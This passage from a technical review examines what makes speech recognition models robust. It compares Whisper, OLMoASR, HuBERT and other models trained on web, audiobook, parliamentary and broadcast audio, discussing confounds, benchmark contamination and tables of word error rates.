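Suppose that the degradation D of a model really depends on its size and on its hours of training audio, plus other influences e:

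D = a + b × size + c × hours + e

Fitting a line to hours alone gives an expected slope of c + b × k rather than c, even if e is unrelated to hours. Here k is the average change in size that goes with each extra hour among the models in the sample. The expected slope underestimates c if the models with more hours happen to be smaller, and overestimates it if they happen to be larger.

The finding in Speech Robust Bench that hours of training data matter little is open to this objection. Speech Robust Bench lists the size and training hours of 19 English models. The four smallest are all versions of Whisper trained on at least 563,000 hours each, so their poor results make hours look less important even if the cause is their size. The list also contains only seven different totals of hours, and nine of the 19 models are versions of Whisper. The comparison is therefore largely between Whisper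 and a few other families, and the evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests.

Putting both variables into one regression would help with size, but not with everything else that comes with a family. Whisper differs from HuBERT XL in at least four ways:

- Whisper trained on varied web audio, HuBERT XL on 60,000 hours of much more uniform recordings.
- All of Whisper's audio had transcripts, but HuBERT XL learned from transcripts only in a final stage on LibriSpeech.
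- Whisper has a decoder, the part of the network that writes the text, which learns which words tend to follow which.
- The families used different training objectives and different augmentation.

Every Whisper model has all of Whisper's features, so a regression on these families cannot separate the features' effects. Radford and colleagues suspect the decoder explains part of Whisper's robustness. They suggest training Whisper without a decoder, or adding a language model to an encoder such as wav2vec 2.0, but did neither in their paper.

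Qwen3-ASR is a more recent example. Ayllon and colleagues think it does well on conversation because it combines sound recognition with a language model, which helps it handle false starts and self-corrections. But Qwen's developers also used 40 million hours of weakly supervised audio, according to *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026). Either fact, or both, could explain the result.

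For many models the relevant facts are not public. Scribe's developer, for example, has published neither the model's size nor its training audio. Speech Robust Bench reports that Whisper coped well with echo and special effects although it was trained with little augmentation, and suggests that its training audio may have included music, film soundtracks and speech from many kinds of rooms. This is plausible, but Whisper base was trained on the same audio and scored 22.5 on special effects, against 2.8 for large-v2, so the data cannot be the whole explanation.

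Models also differ in how closely they fit the public tests. Lebryk and colleagues used a panel of recognisers to find 1,113 errors in VoxPopuli's official transcripts, such as the omission of a speaker's opening "thank you". A check against human corrections confirmed 93% of them. The six open models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced between 18% and 30% of the errors. No model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced over 10%. When the team silenced numbers in the recordings, some models still wrote the right number, in up to about 40% of cases on LibriSpeech.

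This matters for any benchmark that adds noise to public recordings, including Whisper's noise test, much of Speech Robust Bench and the reverberation benchmark. For some of the models, the habit persisted when the team added noise and reverberation, so altering a test set doesn't necessarily make it new to a model. Most of the models with the strongest habit had trained on less than a million hours of audio, far less than Qwen's 40 million. Their scores on such tests may be too high, which could make a comparison understate the benefit of more audio. Lebryk and colleagues do not know how the habit arises, and ask developers to publish what their models trained on.

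### The hypotheses that these comparisons weaken

Comparisons of finished models cannot establish a cause, but they can count against explanations that rely on only one. Whisper base trained on eight times as many hours of audio as Canary, yet its normalised degradation is almost twice Canary's, which counts against the idea that hours of audio alone make a model robust. A developer with a very small model should not expect a huge web corpus to make up for its size.

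Size alone does not make a model robust either. HuBERT XL has more parameters than Whisper medium but more than twice the degradation. It also has three times as many parameters as the self-trained wav2vec 2.0, which was trained on a similar number of hours of audio, but the two have the same score. More parameters may help only when the training audio contains something for the model to learn, though these models are too few to confirm that.

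The comparison most favourable to web audio is between HuBERT XL and Whisper base. Their averages are almost identical, at 33.5 and 33.6, although Whisper base has a thirteenth of the parameters. Whisper base did better in environmental noise (8.7 against 15.5), on accented speech (30.1 against 38.9) and on meetings and dinner parties recorded close to the speaker (47.8 against 71.2). HuBERT XL did far better on audio processing (29.1 against 88.8). Whisper base therefore did better mostly in conditions one would expect in web audio, which makes it harder to attribute Whisper's robustness to scale alone.

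These comparisons do not show that noise in the audio caused Whisper base's advantages. The advantages could equally come from the variety of its audio or from its transcripts, since HuBERT XL had only about 960 hours of transcribed audio. Choosing between these explanations requires training the same model on different audio.

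## Training experiments with web and video-platform audio

Few teams have trained the same recogniser both on web audio and on other audio. OLMoASR comes closest to a controlled test. It is a family of English models that Ngo and colleagues built to study how training data affects a model like Whisper. Other evidence comes from experiments with different aims, most of which changed several things at once.

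### Rebuilding Whisper from public data

Ngo and colleagues gathered about three million hours of English audio from the public internet, with 17 million transcripts, and filtered it down to one million hours. They kept Whisper's network design and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model predicts. OpenAI never published its training code, so they wrote their own. They doubled Whisper's batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each parameter update) and halved the number of updates, so each model trained on as many 30-second segments as Whisper did, up to about 2.2 million hours in total.

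The amount of English audio was also similar. Most OLMoASR models trained on 440,000 distinct hours, going through them about five times. Whisper's training set included 438,000 hours of English audio with English transcripts, according to *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2023).

The table compares the two families at each size. The WERs are averages over 14 test sets of short recordings. Effective robustness is calculated on five of those sets, as explained below.

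| Size | Parameters | OLMoASR, average WER | Whisper, average WER | OLMoASR, effective robustness | Whisper, effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 20.5% | 20.1% | 29 points | 33 points |
| Base | 74 million | 16.6% | 16.9% | 29 points | 32 points |
| Small | 244 million | 13.8% | 13.7% | 29 points | 31 points |
| Medium | 769 million | 12.8% | 12.4% | 34 points | 33 points |
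| Large | 1,550 million | 13.0% | 12.2% | 27 points | 30 points |

The average word error rates (WER) of OLMoASR and Whisper models differ by less than half a percentage point except at the largest size. Retraining the large OLMoASR model on 680,000 distinct hours of audio lowered its WER to 12.6%. On seven sets of long recordings, the two smallest OLMoASR models had lower WERs than their Whisper counterparts, while the larger ones had WERs up to one percentage point higher.

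Whisper and OLMoASR have similar average error rates but do better on different kinds of audio. Whisper made fewer errors at every size on CHiME-6, which contains conversations recorded in people's homes, and on the distant-microphone version of the AMI meetings. At medium size, its WER on CHiME-6 was 25.3%, compared with 28.5% for OLMoASR. OLMoASR was usually better on telephone conversations, with a WER of 14.3% on the CallHome set at the same size, compared with 16.2% for Whisper. Two web collections with nearly equal amounts of English thus produced models that cope with different conditions. Whisper's advantage is on noisy, distant recordings, which are the main subject of the claim about web audio.

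OLMoASR shows that Whisper's accuracy does not depend on anything unique to OpenAI's unpublished data. Both model families were trained on web audio, so the comparison does not show that web audio was necessary.

### Robustness compared with audiobook models

To measure effective robustness, Ngo and colleagues used LibriSpeech test-clean as the reference set. Their harder tests were the close and distant versions of AMI, Common Voice, CHiME-6 and CORAAL, a collection of interviews with speakers of African American English. They compared OLMoASR with 11 models trained on LibriSpeech and showed the result as a plot, but the paper also lists every WER. A line fitted to the LibriSpeech models is:

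logit(1 − β) = 0.82 × logit(1 − WER_ref) − 3.01

OLMoASR-small has a WER of 3.0% on test-clean, from which the line predicts an average of 53.5% on the five harder tests. Its actual average is 24.4%, so its effective robustness is 29 points. This is higher than the 19 to 23 points calculated earlier for Whisper because these five tests are harder than the 13 used there.

The line explains only 44% of the variation among the LibriSpeech models. The model that beats it by the most, about 10 points, is a version of wav2vec 2.0 pre-trained on more varied audio. OLMoASR's advantage is much larger, but as with Whisper, part of it probably comes from using test-clean as the reference set. The medium model's 34-point advantage is also partly due to its poor test-clean score of 3.5%, which is worse than the small model's.

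The plain averages, which do not depend on a reference set, still favour OLMoASR. Its smallest model has an average WER of 35.1% on the five harder tests, compared with 38.6% for the best LibriSpeech model, the self-trained wav2vec 2.0, which has eight times as many parameters. Model size cannot explain OLMoASR's lower error rate, but the hours of transcribed audio might.

Ngo and colleagues also say that OLMoASR has positive relative robustness compared with the LibriSpeech models. This comparison doesn't qualify, for the same reasons as the one between Whisper and wav2vec 2.0.

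Training on web audio may not be the only way to get such results. The paper also lists two NVIDIA models trained on mixtures of datasets, and their average WERs over the 14 sets, 11.3% and 12.4%, are better than any OLMoASR model's. One of them has a WER of 4.3% on Common Voice, against 11.1% for OLMoASR-large, so its mixture probably included similar recordings. But the other also did better on CORAAL, with 13.5% against 18.1% for the best OLMoASR model.

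### Web audio against academic corpora

A fairer test of the replacement claim is to train the same model design separately on each kind of data. Ngo and colleagues did this with their own web audio and OWSM-Eng, the English part of the data behind OWSM, a project led by Carnegie Mellon University to reproduce Whisper from public corpora. They trained the 244-million-parameter model on each dataset for 113,000, 226,000 and 452,000 hours of audio, counted as the total processed in training. Ai2, the research institute that released OLMoASR, says it held the architecture, tokenizer and training recipe constant across its experiments.

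On short recordings, the web model had a lower WER at 113,000 and 226,000 hours, but at 452,000 hours the two models differed by only 0.2 points. The web model had a larger advantage on long recordings. The team attributes this to its web audio being long and unsegmented, unlike the short clips in most academic corpora. If so, the larger advantage is due to recording length rather than noise or variety.

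The shrinking gap is surprising because the academic model repeated its 113,000 hours while the web model kept getting new recordings. Repetition may matter little at this scale, since separate runs on smaller portions of the web audio lost only a couple of points. Even the longest of these runs trained on only about a fifth as much audio as the main OLMoASR models, counting repeats. Web audio may therefore help most early in training, and nobody has tested whether the academic mixture would overtake it later.

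The academic model was trained on OWSM, which contains the training parts of LibriSpeech, TED-LIUM, Common Voice, AMI, VoxPopuli and several other corpora whose test parts Ngo and colleagues used. At least ten of the 14 short-form test sets are therefore in-distribution for the academic model. The web model matched it without this advantage, so the 0.2-point gap probably understates the benefit of web audio on unfamiliar recordings.

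The web models had lower WERs on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, the two test sets that the team considered free of this problem. They were also above the line of expected performance, but that line is a weak baseline. It was fitted to three models that differ only in how long they trained on OWSM-Eng, and its reference set, LibriSpeech, again favours models trained on academic data. The lower WERs are better evidence, though they come from only two test sets. The team checked its web transcripts for overlap with only one test set, TED-LIUM, and removed 286 of 17 million.

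OWSM-Eng also contains web audio. *OWLS* (2025), a study of larger models trained on the same data, lists the contents of the full OWSM mixture, which has 73,000 hours of English for recognition. The largest part of the mixture is 44,000 hours of audiobooks in eight languages. The other seven languages have only about 11,000 hours in the whole mixture, so at least 33,000 of the English hours must be audiobooks. The mixture also includes the transcribed part of VoxPopuli, with its European Parliament speeches, and all 10,000 hours of GigaSpeech, over 7,000 of them from YouTube and podcasts. About a tenth of the English audio therefore already came from the web. If a small proportion of web audio produces most of the benefit, the experiment would not detect that benefit.

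OWSM-Eng's total of 113,000 hours may count some audio more than once. It equals the 73,000 hours of English recognition data plus the 40,000 hours of speech translation data in the OWSM mixture, although Ngo and colleagues don't say they counted it this way. Much of the translation data pairs the same recordings with text in more than one language. One corpus, GigaST, adds translations to GigaSpeech's audio and accounts for 24,000 of the hours. If they did count it this way, OWSM-Eng has well under 113,000 distinct hours, and even the smallest comparison didn't match the two models on distinct audio.

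### One web collection against another

Ngo and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on the 190,000 English hours of YODAS, the YouTube collection, with the same total amount of audio processed in training as for their own web data. The YODAS models were worse at every size, by up to 2.7 points. Web and academic audio differed by only 0.2 points at 452,000 hours, so the choice of web collection can matter more than the choice between the web and academic corpora.

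The transcripts are the most likely cause. YODAS mixes human-written subtitles with automatic ones, and in the team's other experiments, filtering transcripts cut the smallest model's WER by up to 16.5 points, far more than any of these changes of source did. The cause could also be the choice of videos or the number of distinct hours, since OLMoASR's filtered collection is about five times as large.

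*OWSM v4* (Peng, Shakeel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much harm the transcripts in YODAS can do. The team further trained an existing 367-million-parameter OWSM model on 284,000 hours of YODAS, after removing only recordings with the wrong language label. The model's WER on English Common Voice exceeded 100%, because it often got stuck repeating a few words. The team then scored how well each segment's text fitted its audio, and dropped any recording with a segment in the worst tenth for its language. The same training on the remaining 166,000 hours gave a WER of 24.3%.

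They next trained new models on the cleaned YODAS audio together with the earlier OWSM data, which tests the addition claim. For the version with about one billion parameters, the average WER on eight English test sets fell from 8.12% to 7.44%. The largest gain was on the AMI meetings, from 15.66% to 13.09%. WER rose slightly on LibriSpeech test-clean, from 2.36% to 2.56%, and on Earnings22, a set of company earnings calls. Gains on meetings and a small loss on clean audiobooks are what one would expect if the web audio taught the model to handle conversation and difficult rooms. But the web audio also doubled the hours of English, and adding more audiobooks might have improved the average too. The new model also used more detailed spectrograms, with 128 frequency bands instead of 80, which may have contributed to the gain.

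### Search queries, YouTube and call centres

Years earlier, Google had found large gains from adding YouTube audio. *Recognizing Long-Form Speech Using Streaming End-to-End Models* (Narayanan, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2019) compared two recognisers of the same design, each with 120 million parameters. One trained on 56,000 hours of voice searches. The other trained on those searches plus 190,000 hours of YouTube audio, 38,000 hours of speech to distant devices and 4,000 hours of telephone calls, for a total of 288,000 hours.

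The test sets included call-centre recordings, a domain that neither model had trained on. These recordings averaged 220 seconds, while the training clips averaged about six. Narayanan and colleagues therefore trained a second version of each model in a way that simulated long recordings. Half the time, the network began a clip with its memory left over from another clip, as if the two had been joined. The table gives the WER of all four models.

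| Test set | Searches only | Searches only, imitating long recordings | Four domains | Four domains, imitating long recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice searches | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Audiobook in a synthetic voice | 49.0% | 16.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Telephone calls | 17.5% | 17.1% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| YouTube | 69.1% | 61.7% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| Call centre | 58.0% | 53.9% | 34.7% | 25.4% |

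On the call-centre recordings, training on four domains reduced WER from the search model's 58.0% to 34.7%. Missing words accounted for 52.2 of the search model's 58.0 points, and it often output nothing.

The search model had a WER of 49.0% on the synthetic audiobook, which has a single artificial voice and should be easy to recognise, so noise was not the main reason for the errors. Imitating long recordings in training removed about two-thirds of those errors without any new audio, so the length of the recordings was a large part of the problem. On the call-centre set, the same method lowered the WER by only four points. When both models were trained this way, the four-domain model still had less than half the search model's WER on that set, 25.4% against 53.9%.

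Something other than length therefore helps on call-centre audio, but this experiment isn't enough to identify it. The four-domain model trained on five times as many hours, and it was the only model trained on telephone calls, which the team describes as the domain most similar to the call-centre recordings. The 4,000 hours of calls may have helped more than the 190,000 hours of YouTube. Every model also trained with simulated noise, so the gain is on top of any benefit from that noise.

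The advantage of varied data also depends on when training stops. With more training, the search model kept improving on voice searches but got worse on unfamiliar audio. Its WER on YouTube was 34.5% after 50,000 steps and over 60% by the end. A comparison at 50,000 steps would have shown a much smaller advantage.

### YouTube audio in speech synthesis

Speech synthesis provides one of the few tests that hold the number of distinct hours of training audio constant. In *Raon-OpenTTS*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models that speak a given text in the voice of a short sample recording. Whisper large-v3 transcribes the synthetic speech to score the models, and a lower WER means the speech is easier to recognise. The difficult conditions are in the sample recordings, so the model has to copy a voice from, for example, a badly recorded meeting.

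The training pool has 615,000 hours, of which 335,000 come from YouTube-Commons, a collection of openly licensed videos. The team trained one model with 336 million parameters on the whole pool and another on the pool without YouTube-Commons. They also trained one model on 47,000 hours of Emilia, an existing collection for speech synthesis, and one on 47,000 hours sampled from the pool. All four models trained for 200,000 steps. The table gives their word error rates.

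| Sample recordings | Emilia, 47,000 hours | Pool sample, 47,000 hours | Pool without YouTube-Commons, 280,000 hours | Whole pool, 615,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.28% | 1.53% | 2.17% | 1.72% |
| Noisy | 4.02% | 3.90% | 4.21% | 6.79% |
| Wild | 7.35% | 5.97% | 7.62% | 6.15% |
| Expressive | 3.60% | 3.22% | 3.43% | 2.63% |
| Overall | 3.33% | 3.09% | 3.73% | 3.53% |

Adding YouTube-Commons improved results in the wild condition, from 7.62% to 6.15%, but worsened them in the noisy condition, from 4.21% to 6.79%. Kim and colleagues say this comparison does not separate the effect of the amount of audio from the effect of its type. The smaller pool already contained YouTube audio, including 92,000 hours derived from YODAS.

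The condition names are misleading. "Noisy" consists of LibriSpeech test-other and TED talks, which are fairly clear recordings. "Wild" consists of AMI meetings, and for the distant-microphone recordings the team kept only segments that a Whisper model transcribed perfectly. The YouTube audio was not especially noisy either, because software had removed background music and other sounds before training. Whisper large-v3 transcribed that audio and was also used to score the results, which could favour models trained on it.

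The comparison at 47,000 hours is cleaner, and it supports the variety claim. The pool sample did better than Emilia in every condition except clean speech, with the largest gain in the wild condition. But it also did better overall than the whole pool, which is 13 times as large. Either extra hours help little when the number of training steps is fixed, or results vary so much between training runs that differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The paper gives no measure of that variation. The 6.79% in the noisy condition is far from the other three figures and may be due to a small number of badly garbled outputs.

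Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on the noise claim, removing the 15% of training segments that a program estimated to sound worst. WER fell on all three existing benchmarks, for example from 2.19% to 1.97% on Seed-TTS-Eval. On their own benchmark, which has more varied sample recordings, WER rose from 4.30% to 4.67%, and to 5.34% when they removed half of the segments. Poor-sounding audio may therefore help a model cope with difficult samples and slightly harm it elsewhere. But removing it also removes speakers and settings, so the result could equally come from a loss of variety.

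The study also shows that comparing finished models can be misleading about the effect of training data. F5-TTS, an earlier model of the same design and size trained on about 100,000 hours of Emilia, had a WER of 136.03% in the wild condition. When Kim and colleagues trained the same design on the English part of Emilia, the WER was 7.35%, so most of the difference must come from something other than the data.

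### Fine-tuning on web audio

Many developers fine-tune an already trained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of recordings. Fine-tuning on web audio can make a model less robust. Gündüz (2026), in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo, a faster version of large-v3, on 997 hours of Turkish. More than half of the audio was podcasts, and most of the rest was YouTube speech and online lectures.

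On MediaSpeech, a test set taken from the YouTube channels of Turkish media, WER fell from 12.17% to 9.02%. On a private set of about 18 hours, described by its owner as noisy real-world recordings, WER rose from 11.87% to 12.82%. A different team also found worse results after fine-tuning when it put 100 recordings through 20 simulated conditions, with added noise, compression or both. The original model beat all five fine-tuned versions in every group of conditions.

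The likely reason is that Whisper had already trained on far more varied audio than the 997 hours contained. Web audio widens the range of audio that a model trained on audiobooks can handle, but training on a narrow selection of it can reduce that range if the model has already trained on much of the web. Gündüz had built a test from the same broadcast audio as the training data to catch this problem before release. A later fine-tuned version scored better than the original models on this test, so a test drawn from the same source as the training data can hide a loss of robustness.

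The model's design also matters. In another experiment on Kazakh, Gündüz fine-tuned two kinds of model on the same recordings, three times each, and tested them on a different kind of speech from the same corpus. WER rose by 2.23 points for the kind with a decoder, like Whisper, and fell by 3.46 points for the kind without one. Gündüz suspects the decoder caused the difference but did not isolate its effect.

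## Training experiments with parliamentary and broadcast recordings

Parliamentary recordings are a useful check on the evidence from web audio because their sound is fairly clear and uniform, but the speakers come from every part of a country. If a model trained on debates performs better on unfamiliar speech, background noise is unlikely to be the reason.

### Norwegian debates and dialect speech

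In *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus*, Solberg and Ortiz first trained a recogniser on 300 hours of people reading Norwegian sentences aloud. They then trained a copy further on about 100 hours of debates, which linguists had transcribed word for word, including hesitations and dialect words. Both versions used the same separate language model, built from newspaper text, to estimate how likely a sequence of words is.

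The independent test was NB Tale, in which 229 native speakers from 12 dialect areas each talk for two minutes on a subject of their choice. Training on the debates lowered the word error rate (WER) from 48.4% to 37.3%, a 22.9% relative reduction. Dialects with the highest initial WER generally improved more. In Trøndelag, initially the worst area, WER fell from 55.8% to 41.4%, and in Oslo, the best, it fell from 39.0% to 31.3%. Rogaland-Hordaland, in the south-west, was an exception. Its WER started above average, improved by only 17%, and ended as the highest of any area. The spread between areas fell only from 10.9% to 9.8% of the average WER, so most of the narrowing in absolute terms came from the general improvement.

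The experiment cannot separate the effects of unscripted speech and dialect, because the debates differ from the read corpus in both. The readers followed a text in Bokmål, the more common of Norway's two written standards, so they produced few hesitations and few dialect words. Members of parliament tend to use their own dialects when they debate. A wider range of speakers doesn't explain the gain, because the read corpus has almost 1,000 speakers from different regions and the debates have 267.

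The acoustics also changed, since the debate audio came from compressed video files, and no test isolates that change. Solberg and Ortiz also did not add another 100 hours of read speech to measure the effect of quantity alone. Spelling may also have helped, because the transcripts of both the debates and the test contain dialect forms, and the first model's training data had few of these. Parliamentary vocabulary seems not to have helped. With a language model built from the debates and the read sentences, WER on NB Tale was 39.6% instead of 37.3%.

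### Mixing debates with radio

A follow-up experiment controlled the number of hours of training audio. In *Improving Generalization of Norwegian ASR with Limited Linguistic Resources*, Solberg, Ortiz and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four copies of a 300-million-parameter wav2vec 2.0 model. They trained one on radio news and current affairs programmes, one on debates, one on equal parts of each, and one on all the available audio. People had transcribed both the radio programmes and the debates, and the team standardised the spelling across the two sources. The table gives each model's WER without a language model.

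| Test set | Radio, 43.6 hours | Debates, 70.3 hours | Half and half, 70.4 hours | Everything, 114 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates | 19.5% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| Radio | 17.8% | 24.0% | 17.2% | 15.9% |
| Read sentences, NST | 10.6% | 11.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Read sentences, NB Tale | 24.5% | 25.8% | 23.5% | 21.9% |
| Spontaneous speech, NB Tale | 28.9% | 25.8% | 24.4% | 23.0% |

On the last three test sets, which come from neither training source, replacing half of the debates with radio lowered WER by 1.4 to 2.3 points while keeping the number of distinct hours the same. Going from 70 mixed hours to all 114 lowered it by a further 0.6 to 1.6 points. At this scale, adding a second source lowered WER at least as much as adding 60% more audio.

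This is a proper test of the replacement claim, and the result favours variety rather than noise, because nobody chose the radio programmes for their poor sound. It also differs from the image experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, in which a mixture was less robust than the better source alone. The evidence is still thin. Each column represents a single model, so the variation between runs is unknown. The radio model was trained on fewer hours than the mixture, so only the comparison with the debate model is fair. The starting model had also been pre-trained on Swedish audio, most of it radio, which may have made radio easier to learn from.

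De la Rosa, Braaten and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Norwegian Automatic Speech Recognition*, started from the same Swedish model and tested on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in 102 languages. WER was 18.5% after training on about 100 hours of debates, 13.9% after about 400 hours of read speech and 12.4% after both. On this read-speech test, training on debates alone thus gave worse results than training on read speech, but adding debates to read speech improved them.

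The two papers report different WERs even for nearly identical models. On the read NST sentences, the debate model had a WER of 21.5% in de la Rosa and colleagues' test and 11.2% in Solberg and colleagues'. The two teams prepared their transcripts and test clips differently, and that alone may explain the gap, which is several times larger than the effect of mixing sources.

### Danish and Finnish debates

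The Danish corpus, FT Speech, is much larger, at 1,857 hours. Kirkedal and colleagues trained one acoustic model (the component that turns sound into speech units) on its debates and another on a corpus of about 390 hours of read speech. They paired each with language models built from both kinds of text.

They concluded that the debate model transferred well to read speech while the read-speech model failed on debates, but the figures support a weaker claim. When the language model matched the test, the debate model had a WER of 13.1% on read speech, against 8.8% for the model trained on it. The read-speech model had 23.9% on debates, against 14.0% for the debate model. Each model did worse than the one trained on the test source, and the gap was larger for the read-speech model. Its WER on debates rose to 37.5% with a language model built from the read sentences, so more than half of its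 gap to the debate model in that test came from the language model rather than the acoustic model. The debate model did worse on read speech despite having over four times as many hours of training data. The only other test, dictation, came from the same company as the read speech, so the two models were not compared on an independent source.

In *Finnish Parliament ASR corpus*, Virkkunen, Rouhe and colleagues (2022) tested transfer more widely. Their corpus has 3,087 hours of speech from 449 speakers, in two overlapping sets from different years. They trained the same 18.8-million-parameter acoustic model on each set and on both together. Each row of the table uses a single language model, chosen to suit the test.

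| Test set | 2008–2016, 1,559 hours | 2015–2020, 1,783 hours | Combined, 3,087 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates from 2020 | 13.2% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Mainly read speech | 14.3% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| News and broadcasts | 17.6% | 18.1% | 17.0% |
| Colloquial speech donated by the public | 58.8% | 60.1% | 57.4% |

Combining the sets did not improve on the newer set's results for debates, but it lowered WER on the other three tests by 0.5 to 2.6 points. Extra hours from one source can therefore still bring small gains on other kinds of speech after they stop helping on that source, and testing only on debates would miss this. These gains are small compared with the effect of the language model. On the read-speech test, the combined model's WER was 20.4% with a language model built from parliamentary text and 13.8% with one built from newspapers, journals and books.

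Models trained on parliamentary audio recognized colloquial Finnish poorly, no matter how much of that audio they were trained on. Models trained on the donated colloquial speech made fewer than half as many errors. The speakers in parliament vary in age and region, but their formal style doesn't prepare a model for everyday conversation.

### Edited records and the words spoken

The transcripts may be part of the trouble. Finnish parliamentary reporters write "me menemme" where a member said "me mennään", the everyday form of "we go", so a model trained on their records learns to output words that were not spoken. Danish reporters correct slips, so if a member says "oppose" by mistake about a tax the party supports, the record may give the intended word.

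Much like EuroSpeech, *ParCzech4Speech* (Stankov, Kopp and Bojar, 2025) compares the official Czech record with a rough transcript from a version of Whisper, but it matches single words instead of whole segments. The program pairs two words if turning one into the other takes few enough letter changes, and otherwise leaves a gap. Each matched official word then takes the timestamp of its partner in the rough transcript.

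The recogniser transcribed 40.5 million words, and the official record contains 30.6 million. Some of the difference is speech at the start and end of each recording that the record does not cover, so the difference overstates how much the record was edited. The program paired 27.8 million words, of which 25.6 million were identical. The paired words made up 3,308 of the 6,431 hours of recordings.

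How a builder handles the gaps matters for robustness. One version of the corpus keeps only whole sentences without a gap and has about 1,160 hours. Another keeps the stretches between gaps, even if they begin or end mid-sentence, and has about 2,700 hours. Gaps are more likely where a speaker hesitates, restarts or misspeaks, so the first version probably favours fluent and scripted speech. Stankov and colleagues did not train a recogniser on either version, so the effect of the stricter selection on robustness is unknown.

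### VoxPopuli and the advantage of matched audio

Models trained on parliamentary audio have an advantage on tests drawn from parliamentary recordings. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper, without fine-tuning, with models that were pre-trained by self-supervision and then fine-tuned on each test's own training data. On multilingual audiobooks, Whisper's WER was 7.3%, against 9.7% for mSLAM, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. On VoxPopuli, which consists of recordings from the European Parliament, Whisper's WER was 13.6%, against 9.1% for mSLAM and 8.1% for Maestro, another Google model.

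Radford and colleagues suspected two causes. VoxPopuli may have been a major source of the rivals' pre-training audio, and it also has about ten times as much transcribed speech per language for fine-tuning as the audiobook set, which has ten hours. The first cause is plausible for at least one rival, XLS-R (10.6% WER), because its 436,000 hours of pre-training audio included parliamentary proceedings, according to de la Rosa and colleagues. But the comparison can't show how much each cause contributed, and Whisper's scores also depend on its own text standardisation.

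Whisper's 680,000 hours of varied audio didn't make up for a lack of matched audio, even on formal speech that is fairly easy to hear. It did beat one matched model, which had pre-trained on only 10,000 hours of VoxPopuli and had a WER of 15.3%. Anyone who uses VoxPopuli to compare robustness needs to know which models trained on it, just as with LibriSpeech.

### Television subtitles

Broadcast audio covers more settings than parliamentary audio, but the best-known shared experiments on it tested models only on recordings from the broadcaster that supplied the training data. *The 2015 Sheffield System for Transcription of Multi-Genre Broadcast Media* (2015) reports that every team in the 2015 Multi-Genre Broadcast challenge had to train its acoustic model on the same 2,000 or so BBC shows from six weeks of 2008. The development set was 47 BBC shows from one week of the same period. The training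 text was the broadcast subtitles, which may not match the words spoken, according to *Latent Dirichlet Allocation Based Organisation of Broadcast Media Archives* (2015). The Arabic successor, which Ali, Bell and colleagues describe in *The MGB-2 Challenge* (2016), supplied 1,200 hours from 19 Aljazeera programmes and emphasised dialect diversity. Fixed training data makes systems easy to compare, but it rules out comparing kinds of training audio.

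In *Leveraging Broadcast Media Subtitle Transcripts for Automatic Speech Recognition and Subtitling*, Poncelet and Van hamme (2025) trained Flemish speech models on 240 hours of speech with exact transcripts, from news reading to face-to-face conversation, plus either 720 or 2,000 hours of subtitled television. One version treated the subtitles as exact transcripts. In another, a single encoder processed all the audio, but one decoder learned to write the exact words and a second learned to write subtitles. A small extra network block converted the encoder's output into a form suited to subtitles. With this separation, the decoder that writes exact words was not trained on the errors in subtitles.

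| Training data | WER on mixed speech | WER on television |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transcripts only | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| With 720 hours of subtitles, treated as exact | 13.7% | 30.3% |
| With 720 hours of subtitles, separate decoder | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| With 2,000 hours of subtitles, treated as exact | 97.7% | 94.2% |
| With 2,000 hours of subtitles, separate decoder | 8.3% | 9.7% |

The same television audio made the model far worse or clearly better, depending on how the model used the subtitles. With a separate decoder, adding television audio also improved results on mixed speech, where television was not the matching source. This is good evidence for the addition claim, but neither test was wholly new to the combined model. The mixed-speech test comes from the same corpus as the exact transcripts, and the television test comes from the same shows as the subtitles. The gain could also come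 from quantity alone, because no version was trained with 720 hours of other audio instead. Nearly tripling the television audio improved results by only another 0.3 to 0.5 points.

### The national libraries' Whisper models

The largest collections of subtitled broadcasts belong to public institutions, and two national libraries have used them to fine-tune Whisper. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning on 56,514 hours of audio, including about 27,000 hours of television, 22,000 of parliamentary debates and 7,000 from YouTube. OpenAI had trained Whisper on only 2,119 hours of Swedish. Fine-tuning the largest model reduced its WER from 7.8% to 5.4% on FLEURS, from 9.5% to 4.1% on Common Voice and from 11.3% to 5.2% on NST, an average reduction of 47%. The fine-tuned Whisper small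 had a lower WER than OpenAI's largest model on all three test sets, so for a language with little audio in Whisper's original training data, adding more audio reduced errors more than a sixfold increase in model size did.

That is a strong result for recognising Swedish, but weak evidence about robustness. All three tests consist of people reading prompts, and part of NST was in the training data. The library thought models trained on web audio miss many kinds of speaker, so it added dialect recordings, but only 54 hours of them, and it published no results by dialect. It also didn't train a version without television, parliament or YouTube, so its results don't show which source produced the gain.

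The Norwegian library's results have the same limits. *Whispering in Norwegian* (Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2024) used 22,184 hours of training audio, about three-quarters of it from the state broadcaster's subtitled programmes. The subtitles would differ from an exact transcription by about 30% of words. Word error rate on FLEURS still fell from 10.4% to 6.6%, after a second stage of training on about 6,000 hours with cleaner text. The team scored the model only on scripted and read speech, where models are easiest to compare, and checked long recordings by inspection because Norwegian lacked suitable test sets. The model therefore has no published score on conversation or noisy speech.

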